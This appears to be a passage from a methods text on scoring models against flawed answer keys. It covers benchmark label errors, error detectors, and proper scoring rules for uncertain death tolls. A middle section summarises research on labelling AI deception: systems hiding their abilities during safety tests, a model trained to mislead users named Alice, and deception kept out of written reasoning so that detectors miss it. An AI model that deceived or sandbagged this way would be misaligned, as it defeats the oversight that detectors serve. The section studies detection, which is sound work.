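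Guo fitted a curve to this pattern, and it predicted the results for two other families of classifiers on the same images to within 2.4 points on average. It was less accurate on new images. For ImageNet-V2, a later collection made in the same way, it predicted that 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed would have wrong labels, but 67% did. A builder with new material therefore can't rely on the curve for the error rate and has to audit the items that every model fails.

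Selecting test items that models get wrong doesn't always produce an answer key with many errors. ImageNet-A contains photographs that fooled earlier classifiers, yet Guo's volunteer rejected only 10% of the labels they could judge (margin 5% to 16%), which is no higher than in ImageNet itself. The most likely reason is that ImageNet-A's builders hand-picked clear pictures of single objects after the selection. When Guo ran a similar selection on ImageNet images without that step, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24%. The evidence for ImageNet-A is still thin, because the volunteer found 60 of the 200 images they checked unclear. The share of wrong labels among the 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of those 60 are wrong.

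Checking the answers to the questions that most models fail also keeps a test hard. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers failed, and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as correctly labelled pictures of one object. Other models, which were not used to select the images, averaged 22% on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, compared with 79% on ImageNet as a whole.

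Correcting a key may change the ranking of systems very little. On the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, the rankings of the 103 models before and after correction had a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means an identical order), and the top ten moved by at most two places. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the corrected key marked 26% of its earlier errors as correct but 13% of its earlier correct answers as wrong.

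Comparisons between kinds of models can be more sensitive to errors in the key. Models trained on images with captions scored 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-Hard than expected from their ordinary ImageNet accuracy when graded with the original key, but 2.1 points higher than expected with a corrected one. However, AI judges supplied some of those corrections. On the half of the benchmark that people had relabelled, the shortfall only shrank from 12.5 points to 8.4.

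### What automatic detectors find and miss

Relabelling is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to find wrong labels automatically. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021. It trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. A label is suspect when the classifier is unusually confident in a different one. Other methods use signals from the training process, such as how long a classifier takes to learn each label. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared many of these methods on image and tabular data in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* and found that none was best in every case. In their test, each method had to flag as many items as there were wrong labels, but an evaluator won't know that number without an audit.

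For language models, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, adapted a method from exam design. Item response theory describes how the chance of a correct answer changes with ability:

chance of matching the key = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*s* − *b*)))

Here *s* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* sets how steep the curve is. The chance of matching the key goes from *c* for very weak models to *d* for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1, so that stronger models match the key more often, and once with *d* fixed at 0, so that they match it less often. If the second curve fits better, the key may be wrong.

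One study looked for errors in answer keys using 114 models' answers to nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items ranked most suspicious, 95% had wrong keys. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%. When only seven models were available, the simpler method did slightly better.

Both figures may make the method look better than it is. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, decided which keys were wrong after considering the opinions of several strong models, so a mistake common to strong models could be counted as an error in the key. Land and Bikel warn that the same pattern appears when weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer. They treat the flagged items as a list for people to review, not as corrections.

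Flagged items can also show that a model shares the key's errors. One of the models, a reward model (which scores other models' answers during training), matched the key on 78% of the preference items with suspect keys, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on the benchmark's answers or on data with the same faults.

Error detectors fail when errors are common and follow the same pattern. In RVL-CDIP, 84% of the letters that Larson and Leach moved to another category were memos. A classifier trained on the original labels learns to confidently label many memos as letters. Stamped numbers, which lawyers added to the pages for lawsuits against tobacco companies, make the wrong labels easier to learn. A program given only those numbers can correctly predict the category 69% of the time. Classifiers trained on the original labels relied on the stamps mostly for pages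 whose labels were wrong.

Larson and Leach ran confident learning, a method for finding label errors, with eleven classifiers on the 40,000 test pages. Their own review had found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages. Confident learning gave estimates between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on the classifier, and found at most 23% of the bad labels. With the most accurate classifier, it found 10.5%, the lowest share of the eleven.

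| Category | Bad labels found by people | Pages flagged by confident learning | Share of bad labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 12% |
| Budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 15% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Specification | 3.4% | 3.5% | 36% |
| Résumé | 1.5% | 1.6% | 32% |

Letters have nine times as many bad labels as specifications, but confident learning flagged only 1.6 times as many of their pages. An evaluator who relied on it would conclude that the key was about equally good for both. Item response theory would probably have the same problem, although Larson and Leach did not test it. It estimates a model's ability largely from agreement with the key, so if most of the key shared one error, the models that had learned that error would appear strongest.

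Language models can also check labels one by one, but their reliability varies with the material. Guo tested two, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on image labels. Together they found 68% of the wrong labels on ImageNet images that classifiers had failed on, but only one of the 14 that the volunteer had found in ImageNet-A. An automatic method can find errors to fix, but people need to relabel a random sample to estimate how many it missed.

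### Error rates in current benchmarks

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. Newer benchmarks are not clearly better. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, collects error figures for several that developers still use. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) adds error counts for English question sets that its developers checked with AI reviewers before translating them into Korean.

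| Benchmark | What the check found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | Errors in an estimated 6.5% of questions | *Jais 3* |
| ArabicMMLU (exam questions in Arabic) | Wrong keys limit scores to about 96% | *Jais 3* |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | Developers revised 28 of 89 tasks | *Jais 3* |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 668 of 2,500 items confirmed without changes | *HLE-Verified* |
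| Web Questions (short factual answers) | 13.4% of answers wrong | *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 2.8% of answers wrong | *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.1% of answers wrong | *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. A revised task may have had unclear instructions rather than a wrong answer. For Humanity's Last Exam, experts revised 1,143 items and left 689 as uncertain, but some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Among the items that failed the first check, 37% of the mathematics answers were wrong, whereas in physics, engineering and the humanities the experts couldn't tell whether most answers were right. An audit may therefore not produce a clear error rate in the subjects where a key is hardest to check.

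The experts who checked Humanity's Last Exam could also compare each answer with repeated attempts by strong AI models. Some corrections may therefore have moved the key towards answers models tend to give, which could explain part of the rise in scores described earlier. The revision also made models look less overconfident. On the items with a corrected question or answer, a measure of the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28.

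Hard items have more errors in some benchmarks but not in others. In the medical audit, the key was suspect for at least 59 (55%) of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, but for at most 66 (13%) of the other 505. The AI auditor may share the models' misconceptions, but it couldn't see which questions they had missed. Removing all 125 suspect questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three points. As with ImageNet-Hard, the ranking hardly changed, with only one tie broken.

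Land and Bikel's detector flagged 32% of the hard chat items in RM-Bench, a test for reward models, compared with 15% of the easy ones. In the hard items, the answer marked better was often terse and the one marked worse was detailed, so the key could be wrong about which was more helpful. But in a set of mathematics problems, the detector flagged fewer than 1% of items at each of five difficulty levels, and the reasoning puzzles in the table are almost free of errors. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to make a key unreliable. Errors are concentrated in items that builders selected because models failed them, and in questions without an easily verifiable answer.

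These audits also did not sort items by how much harm a wrong answer would do, which is different from how difficult the item is. The closest evidence comes from Land and Bikel's safety items, which test whether a model can recognise a proper response to a dangerous request. The detector flagged about 5% to 6% of them in RM-Bench, with no increase from easy to hard. This is only partly reassuring, because Land and Bikel had first removed items on which all the models gave the same answer, and a large share of those were safety items. Most of the removed items were probably correct, but this method can't find an error in the key that every model repeats.

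### Labels for deception

For some serious risks, nobody yet has a set of labels that an audit could confirm. Testing a detector that warns when an AI system is trying to deceive people, for example, requires examples of both deception and honesty. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that these examples are missing for the most dangerous kind, strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. For instance, a system might hide its abilities during a safety test.

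A false statement isn't enough to show deception. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether a facility is secure. The model learns from its instructions that there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, which MASK would label a lie. But the answer described the agent's posture and steady gaze, as in a novel, which suggests that the model was writing fiction. When researchers asked Gemini what sort of person would write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

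Other labels may be wrong because they describe a trained reflex as a plan. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but the model may do so without aiming to mislead her. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under most questioning. Labelling its answer a lie assumes that it still treated "I am Gemini" as true.

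One way round this is to label an example as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels as sound for current models, but the labels miss any deception that the model doesn't write down. Suppose 100 transcripts are deceptive and the reasoning reveals it in 80. The other 20 will be labelled honest. A detector that only searches the reasoning for stated intentions will get a perfect score while missing a fifth of the deception, and one that catches all 100 will appear to raise 20 false alarms. A system capable enough to keep its plans out of its written reasoning is also likely to be more dangerous, so these labels would be least reliable for the systems where errors matter most.

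Relabelling a random sample wouldn't solve this, because a second reader would see the same transcript. Smith and colleagues propose experiments on the model instead. Researchers can rerun a scenario with small changes to what the other person knows or believes. If the model's false statements change to fit, it is more likely to be deceiving strategically. This takes far more work per label than reading a transcript, and Smith and colleagues do not claim that it would settle every case.

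## Scoring a numerical answer against a credible range

Even a careful audit may leave several plausible values. Suppose the best available count for a war is 10,000 deaths, but informed people would accept anything from 8,000 to 20,000. This span is the *credible range*. An evaluator must decide how to score a model that answers 6,000, 9,000 or 19,000. The usual scoring rules depend on everyone meaning the same thing by a war death, and a range that mixes rival definitions raises different problems.

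### Five ways to score one answer

The simplest score is the answer's distance from the best value. It ignores the range, so if the best value is 10,000, answers of 6,000 and 14,000 both count as 4,000 off, although only 14,000 falls within the range.

A pass-or-fail rule accepts any answer inside the range. It is easy to explain, and it doesn't penalise a model for missing a best value that may be wrong. But it gives 9,000 and 19,000 the same passing score, and it fails 7,900 and 79 alike. A score based on distance from the nearest edge of the range, with no penalty inside it, would penalise 79 more than 7,900.

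An evaluator can also calculate an answer's smallest and largest possible errors. An answer of 9,000 is exactly right if 9,000 people died and 11,000 too low if 20,000 died. This requires no assumption about which values in the range are likelier, and it can still show that one answer is better than another. For example, 7,000 is closer than 6,000 to every value in the range. The evaluator has to compare the two answers at each possible death toll to see this, because their possible errors (1,000 to 13,000 and 2,000 to 14,000) overlap.

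If someone can say how likely each value is, the evaluator can average the error over all of them. Suppose the chances are 30% for 8,000 deaths, 40% for 10,000, 20% for 14,000 and 10% for 20,000. The average error of a 9,000 answer is then

0.3 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 11,000 = 2,800

| Score | Answer 6,000 | Answer 9,000 | Answer 19,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best value | 4,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
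| Pass or fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Distance to the nearest edge | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Best and worst possible error | 2,000 to 14,000 | 0 to 11,000 | 0 to 11,000 |
| Average error | 5,200 | 2,800 | 8,000 |

An answer of 19,000 has a larger average error than 6,000, even though only 19,000 passes, because so high a toll is unlikely. Averaging makes the fullest use of what people know, but someone has to supply the probabilities. For UCDP's counts, the probabilities can come from the distribution fitted to its coders' opinions, but the average error then inherits all that distribution's weaknesses.

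Even the ideal answer here, 10,000, has an average error of 2,400. This minimum is higher for wars whose tolls are less certain, so a model will tend to look worse on those wars even if its answers are just as good.

### Differences or ratios

An error of 1,000 deaths is small for a war that killed 500,000 people but enormous for one that killed 200. Dividing the answer by the truth puts errors for both wars on a common scale. The usual measure is the absolute value of ln(answer ÷ truth), which is 0.69 whether the answer is half the truth or double it. Percentage errors aren't symmetric in this way, because an answer can't be more than 100% too low but can be 900% too high. A model that is unsure can therefore improve its percentage score by guessing low.

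The choice between differences and logarithms can change the result. In the example above, 19,000 has a much larger average error than 6,000 using differences, but both have an average error of 0.58 using logarithms, which corresponds to being wrong by a factor of about 1.8.

Scoring by difference suits decisions that depend on the number of people, such as how much food to send. Scoring by ratio is better for testing whether a model knows the rough scale of events of different sizes. If the evaluation is meant to reflect harm, an evaluator who uses ratios should weight each war by its stakes, because logarithmic scoring otherwise counts a war with 200 deaths as much as one with 500,000.

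The log error is undefined when the truth or the answer is zero. A common fix is to add 1 to both, but the number added is arbitrary and can change the error a great deal. If nobody died and the model answers 1, adding 1 gives an error of ln(2 ÷ 1) = 0.69, while adding 0.1 gives ln(1.1 ÷ 0.1) = 2.40. If many of the cases are zeros, it is safer to score separately whether anyone died and, where people did die, how many.

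### Why pass rates rise where least is known

Pass-or-fail scoring is seriously flawed when some ranges are wider than others, because a model passes more often where the range is wider, even if it is no more accurate there. Suppose a model is equally accurate in well-covered and thinly covered wars. In both, the natural logarithms of its answers form a bell curve around the logarithm of the true toll with a standard deviation of 0.4, so about two thirds of the answers are within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. If the credible range is the true toll plus or minus 5% in well-covered wars, and from half to double the true toll in thinly covered ones, the model passes about 10% of the time in the first group and 92% in the second.

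The share of answers that pass is

Φ(ln(*U* / *t*) / *s*) − Φ(ln(*L* / *t*) / *s*)

where *t* is the true toll, *L* and *U* are the ends of the range, *s* is the standard deviation and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*.

| Spread of the model's answers | Pass rate, plus or minus 5% | Pass rate, half to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 61% |

The model passes 92% of the time for wars where little is known about the toll and 10% of the time for wars where the toll is well established. If its answers for the thinly covered wars were twice as scattered, it would still pass 61% of the time. An evaluator could easily conclude that poor coverage does no harm, or even helps.

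Scoring an answer by its distance to the nearest edge of the range doesn't solve this. With a spread of 0.4 in both groups, the average distance on a log scale is about 0.27 for the narrow ranges and 0.013 for the wide ones.

One remedy is to allow the same tolerance everywhere, such as a factor of 1.5 either side of the best value, but this can make the model look worse in thinly covered wars even when it is equally accurate in both groups. If the best values were all correct, the model would pass 69% of the time in both groups. If 95% of the best values for thinly covered wars are instead between half and double the true value, and their errors are unrelated to the model's, the pass rate there drops to 55%. If the model and the best values share errors, the model could look better there instead.

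Another remedy is to use the widest range for every war, which gives a pass rate of 92% in both groups. But the evaluator then loses precision where the reference is good. A model with half the spread would pass almost every time, so a large improvement would raise the pass rate by only about eight points.

The evaluator can also score a simple baseline, such as repeating the previous year's toll, and report how much the model improves on it. This shows when a range is so wide that almost any guess would pass. In such cases, the comparison leaves little room to measure skill, because a perfect model can gain only ten percentage points over a baseline that passes 90% of the time.

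Pass rates are therefore best used to compare models on the same wars, or on wars with similarly wide ranges. The best and worst possible errors are safer for comparing performance on well-known and poorly known wars, though they will often be too far apart to support a conclusion.

### Coarsening answers to match the reference

Flood maps have a similar problem, because the people who draw them can be sure of a flood's general area but not its exact outline. Randall and Heisenberg (2026), in *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels*, propose scoring such maps at a lower resolution, a method they call adaptive resolution label aggregation.

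The evaluator divides the reference map into a grid of squares and calculates the share of flooded pixels in each. If the share reaches a chosen threshold, the evaluator labels the whole square flooded; otherwise, the square is labeled dry. The evaluator then does the same to the model's map and compares the two coarse maps. The model doesn't need retraining, because only the scoring changes.

Randall and Heisenberg tried this on a model's map of the floods in Emilia-Romagna, Italy, in May 2023. Clouds had hidden parts of the flood from the people who labelled the satellite images, so the model lost points for marking water there. Its precision (the share of the area it marked as flooded that was also flooded in the reference) rose from 0.52 at the original resolution of 10 metres per pixel to 0.80 with squares 2.56 kilometres across and a threshold of 2.5%. Its F1 score, which combines precision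 with recall (the share of the reference's flooded area that the model also marked), rose from 0.49 to 0.71.

Recall was still only 0.63 on the coarse map. Randall and Heisenberg conclude that the model's main fault is missing floods, whereas the original scores had suggested that it marked too many. Their figures partly contradict this contrast. If the original precision and F1 score cover the same pixels, recall was about 0.46 before coarsening, so the model already appeared to miss a lot of flooding.

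Coarsening also makes the task easier, regardless of label quality. With a threshold of 2.5%, a whole square counts as flooded even if water covers only a small part of it, so a model could score well in a badly flooded region by marking water almost anywhere. This may account for some of the rise in precision. Scoring a crude baseline at the same resolution would show how much.

Randall and Heisenberg also compared their method with two others on two small examples, using invented model predictions and corrected labels. One alternative ignores pixels near the edge of the flood, and the other gives those pixels partial values.

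| Example | Precision on corrected labels | Coarsened | Edges ignored | Partial values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded forest | 0.908 | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.760 |
| Cloud cover | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.618 |

Coarsening came closest to the right figure in both examples, but it was only slightly closer than ignoring the edges. Its more important advantage is that, in the forest example, it kept a real model error that ignoring the edges almost entirely removed. Two examples are too few to show how coarsening would do elsewhere, especially as the researchers had set each method's parameters to suit the size of the label errors.

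The method can hide real errors smaller than a square. Randall and Heisenberg accept this because no one could confirm such errors with labels that imprecise anyway. They suggest reporting scores at several resolutions when the size of the label errors is unknown. To compare regions, an evaluator should use the same square size across the whole map. Larger squares in cloudy regions would raise the scores there, just as wide ranges raise pass rates in thinly covered wars.

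Evaluators can coarsen death tolls too, by checking only whether the model and the reference agree that a war killed hundreds, thousands or tens of thousands. This suits vague records, but it can score answers wrongly when the toll is near a boundary. An answer of 990 would fail against a reference of 1,010, while 9,900 would pass.

### Scoring probabilities and intervals

Because a model can also be uncertain, an evaluator may ask it for the probability of each possible toll instead of a single number. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score when it reports the probabilities it actually assigns.

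The *logarithmic score* is −ln *f*(*y*), where *f*(*y*) is the probability the forecast gave to the correct value *y*. For a quantity that can take any value, such as a temperature, *f*(*y*) is the height of the forecast's curve at *y*. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gave the right answer a probability of 80% scores 0.22, and one that gave it 1% scores 4.6. To see why the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.61, and stating 90% gives 0.76.

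The logarithmic score doesn't account for how far the rest of the forecast was from the answer. It becomes infinite if the forecast gave the answer zero probability, which happens easily with death tolls because so many values are possible.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) takes distance into account. If *F*(*x*) is the forecast's probability of a value no higher than *x*, then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

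where **1**[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. An equivalent formula is E|*Z* − *y*| − ½ E|*Z* − *Z*′|, where E means the average and *Z* and *Z*′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the answer, and the second stops the score from penalising honest uncertainty too heavily. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is just the size of the error.

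*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the score with two forecasts of deaths in a month. A confident forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. A cautious one gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120.

| Deaths recorded | CRPS of the confident forecast | CRPS of the cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 | 0.5² × 120 = 30 |
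| 101 | 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 | 0.5² × 101 + 0.5² × 19 = 30 |

If both outcomes are equally common, the cautious forecast averages 30, which is better than the confident forecast's 41.41. But if fewer than about 36% of months have 101 deaths, the confident forecast has the better average.

Asking for a full distribution is often impractical with a language model, so some evaluators ask for an interval instead. For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models 1,000 numerical questions about events reported between September 2025 and January 2026. The models had to give ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. All of them were overconfident, and even the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the answer only 79.1% of the time. Most models' ranges contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

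Coverage alone would reward a model for giving absurdly wide intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also use a score that penalises width. For an interval from *l* to *u* and an answer *y*, it is

ln *u* − ln *l*, plus (2/*α*) × (ln *l* − ln *y*) if *y* is below the interval, or (2/*α*) × (ln *y* − ln *u*) if *y* is above it

For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.1, so the penalty for missing is 20 times the distance to the nearest edge of the model's interval (not the reference's credible range). The logarithms stop questions with very large answers from dominating the average.

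The score still treats the reference as exact, so it can reward overconfidence. For the war with a best value of 10,000, a model that gives 9,500 to 10,500 scores 0.10, and one that gives 8,000 to 20,000 scores 0.92, where lower is better. Averaging the score over the four plausible tolls used earlier reverses the ranking. The narrow interval contains only one of them and scores 3.57, while the wide one contains all four and still scores 0.92.

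### Forecasting the record instead of the truth

A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe about the value the evaluator scores against. If that value is an imperfect record, the best score goes to the best forecast of the record, as Ferro (2017) showed in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*. A forecaster who is worse at predicting the truth can then get a better score. Ferro also warns that if the quality of the records changes over time, the scores will change too and may hide real changes in the forecasts.

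Suppose the truth *x* follows a bell curve with mean *μ*₀ and variance *σ*₀², and the record *y* equals the truth plus an unrelated error with mean zero and variance *ω*². A forecast is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *v*. Leaving out a constant, its logarithmic score against the truth is

*S*(*f*, *x*) = ½ ln *v* + (*x* − *μ*)² / (2*v*)

Suppose the forecast has the right mean, and the truth and the error each have variance 1, so the records have variance 2. If the evaluator uses *y* in place of *x*, the average score is ½ ln *v* + 2 / (2*v*). This is 1.00 for the right forecast, with variance 1, and 0.85 for a forecast with variance 2. The evaluator would choose the wrong forecast because its score is lower, and more data would make that choice look more certain.

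Reference errors also lower the measured coverage of intervals. In this example, a model whose 90% intervals contain the truth exactly 90% of the time would cover only 76% of the recorded values. The best models on QuantSightBench have similar coverage, but reference errors probably explain little of their overconfidence, because the benchmark's answers are mostly published figures, such as the confirmed deaths in an air crash.

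Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, compare two corrections. Ferro's replaces *S* with a score *S*_F whose average over the possible records, for any given truth, equals the score against that truth:

E[*S*_F(*f*, *Y*) | *X* = *x*] = *S*(*f*, *x*)

Here *X* and *Y* stand for the truth and the record before anyone knows their values. In the bell-curve case, this amounts to subtracting the variance of the error:

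*S*_F(*f*, *y*) = ½ ln *v* + ((*y* − *μ*)² − *ω*²) / (2*v*)

Naveau and Bessac's own correction works in the opposite direction. It starts from the record and averages the score over the truths that could lie behind it:

*S*_NB(*f*, *y*) = E[*S*(*f*, *X*) | *Y* = *y*]

In the bell-curve case, this becomes

*S*_NB(*f*, *y*) = ½ ln *v* + (*c* + (*ŷ* − *μ*)²) / (2*v*)

*ŷ* = (*ω*²*μ*₀ + *σ*₀²*y*) / (*σ*₀² + *ω*²)

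*c* = *ω*²*σ*₀² / (*σ*₀² + *ω*²)

Here *ŷ* is the best estimate of the truth given the record, and *c* is the variance that remains around it. When a record is extreme, the estimate is closer to the mean than the record is, because extreme records are more likely to contain large errors.

Both corrections have the same average, which is the average the evaluator would get by scoring against the truth.

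| Forecast variance | Average score without correction | Average score with either correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (right for the truth) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 (right for the record) | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Ferro's score varies more from case to case than Naveau and Bessac's. If the right forecast has mean 0 and the record is 2, the ordinary score is 2, Ferro's is 1.5 and Naveau and Bessac's is 0.75. Over many cases in this example, the variance of Ferro's score is 16 times that of Naveau and Bessac's, so an evaluator using Ferro's would need 16 times as many cases for an equally precise average.

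Naveau and Bessac's correction is less noisy than Ferro's, but it needs the distribution of the truth as well as the distribution of the errors, while Ferro's needs only the latter. When the records are very poor, *ŷ* is close to *μ*₀ whatever they contain, and the score mostly measures whether the forecast agrees with the evaluator's assumptions. An evaluator who has good evidence about the errors but little about the truth should still prefer Ferro's correction.

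Bessac and Naveau (2021) later tested their correction on simulated data in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*. A statistical test using ordinary scores rejected perfect forecasts too often, while their corrected score did about as well as scoring against the truth. The simulation assumed that the evaluator knew the distributions exactly, which is unlikely with war deaths. They also give formulas for errors that multiply the true value, as with rainfall. Errors of this kind suit death tolls better than errors that add to the true value. Where no formula exists, a computer can draw many plausible true values for each record, score the forecast against each and average the scores.

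A correction for errors that average zero does not correct for undercounting. Suppose the records contain on average half the deaths, so their logarithms are 0.69 too low. Suppose also that the logarithms of the true tolls have variance 1 and that the evaluator applies Ferro's correction with the right error variance. A forecast centred on the true tolls then scores 0.74, and one centred on half the true tolls scores 0.50, where lower is better. The correction removes the effect of the noise, but the evaluator still rewards forecasts that are half as high as they should be.

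Bessac and Naveau note that their model is easy to adapt to records that are too low on average, but the evaluator has to know by how much. A yes-or-no forecast shows what this involves. Suppose each month has a 50% chance of a killing in some district, and monitors miss 40% of the months with killings but never invent one. They will record killings in 30% of months. The ordinary logarithmic score prefers a forecast of 30% (0.61) to the correct 50% (0.69). Ferro's condition gives these corrected scores:

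killing recorded: (*S*(yes) − 0.4 × *S*(no)) / 0.6

no killing recorded: *S*(no)

*S*(yes) and *S*(no) are the ordinary scores when a killing happened and when it didn't. The forecast of 50% now averages 0.69 and the forecast of 30% averages 0.78, so the correct forecast gets the better (lower) score. But the 0.4, the share of violent months that monitors miss, has to be correct for each district. If monitors miss 70% of the violent months in remote districts and the evaluator uses 40% everywhere, forecasts that are too low will still score better than correct ones in those districts.

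### How the VIEWS challenge scores forecasts of war deaths

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a conflict forecasting project run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, held a public forecasting challenge in 2023/24. Thirteen teams predicted how many people would die each month in conflicts involving a state. They could forecast for whole countries, for squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres in Africa and the Middle East, or both. They forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only data from before that year, and they also forecast July 2024 to June 2025, which had not yet happened.

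The organisers score forecasts against UCDP's best figure and define the task as predicting deaths as UCDP reports them, so a team that correctly adjusted its forecasts for unreported deaths would tend to lose points. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) also planned, in the preprint that set out the rules, to grade the final year against UCDP's provisional data because the final figures would not be ready.

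Teams submitted up to 1,000 possible values for each month, which together represent a probability distribution. The main score is the CRPS. There are two secondary scores:

- A logarithmic score uses eleven bins: 0, 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and so on up to 1,001 or more. The organisers add one value to every bin, so no outcome has a probability of zero and the penalty can't be infinite. The bins also tolerate larger errors for larger tolls, but the top one is so wide that a forecast of 1,100 deaths gets full marks when 50,000 died.
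- An interval score has the same form as the one in QuantSightBench, but without logarithms.

An earlier VIEWS competition used the logarithm of deaths plus one. Hegre and colleagues dropped this because adding one is arbitrary and 87% of country-months have no recorded deaths. They also expected scoring on raw counts to favor models that predict some deaths.

When errors are scored in raw counts, the largest wars dominate the averages. If one forecast is 8,000 and the record is 10,000, the error of 2,000 equals the combined error from missing every death in 100 months with 20 deaths each. For a benchmark that always predicts no deaths, the CRPS equals the recorded toll, and Ethiopia and Ukraine produced nine of its ten worst scores. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which describes another forecasting model, lists 57,166 conflict deaths in Ukraine for the final year, August 2024 to July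 2025, more than three times as many as in any other country. A 10% error in that reference figure would be about 5,700 deaths.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect in the forecasts for small squares. Across the six test years, the main model's average CRPS had a correlation of 0.99998 with the number of recorded deaths, so a year's score mostly shows how violent the year was. In 2019, the model scored 12% better than a prediction of no deaths anywhere, but in the much deadlier 2022 it scored only 1% better.

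The choice of score can reverse a ranking. For countries in 2023, one benchmark repeated the data from October 2022, the last month available, and added a little uncertainty.

| Forecast for 2023 | CRPS | Binned logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 53.54 | 1.61 |
| Same deaths as in October 2022 | 678.96 | 1.12 |

Repeating the old figures was more than 12 times as bad on the CRPS, because a few very high counts did not recur. It was better on the binned score because it was correct for more countries.

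Large wars can reasonably count for more, since more people die in them. But Hegre and colleagues write that early warnings are most useful before large-scale violence breaks out in places with little previous violence, and those places hardly affect the average. Mittermaier and colleagues therefore also ranked the models within each country and averaged the ranks. Their model came fifth out of six on the CRPS. About half the countries had no recorded deaths, and there it lost to benchmarks that predicted zero, because it always allowed a small chance of violence. When they counted only the countries and years with recorded deaths, it came first.

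The second ranking includes only cases chosen after the event because violence occurred, so it doesn't penalize false alarms in peaceful places, and a model could improve its rank by predicting violence everywhere. Mittermaier and colleagues' model also did well on the full set of squares, where false alarms do count, and took first place at that level in the challenge's evaluation of the final year. Because the selection relies on UCDP's records, a country whose killings never reached UCDP would count as peaceful, and a model that correctly warned of them would get no credit in either ranking.

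## When experts or parties dispute the reference answer

Even after careful checking, capable people sometimes defend different answers to the same item in an answer key. The evaluator then needs to find out why they disagree, because a dispute about what to count requires a different remedy from a dispute about how many things fit the definition.

### Why people disagree

Two historians can accept the same facts about a war and still give different death tolls because they use different definitions. One may count only people killed in battle, while the other counts all excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in peacetime, including those from hunger and disease. An evaluator can test for this by asking each historian for a toll under the other's definition. If their figures match under each definition, they don't disagree about the war itself.

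People can also agree on a definition but rely on different evidence. Tabeau and Zwierzchowski (2013), cited by Vesco and colleagues, found published estimates of excess deaths from about 25,000 to 329,000 for the war in Bosnia-Herzegovina, and from 75,000 to 2.2 million for Cambodia in the 1970s. The highest figure is 13 times the lowest for Bosnia and 29 times for Cambodia. Vesco and colleagues attribute the gaps to missing information, possible double counting, poor sources and reliance on a single source. An evaluator shouldn't use such a spread as a credible range, since one careless estimate can widen it.

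Some sources have an interest in reporting a high or low number. In Ukraine, as described earlier, Russia under-reported its own deaths by 30% and each side exaggerated the other's losses. If 10,000 Russian soldiers had died, Russia would have reported about 7,000 and Ukraine more than 10,000. Two figures biased in opposite directions can therefore bracket the truth if both count the same thing, but figures for "losses" often include the wounded. Averaging the two is less reliable because the biases may differ in size. If Ukraine had reported 16,000, the midpoint would be 11,500, which is 1,500 too high.

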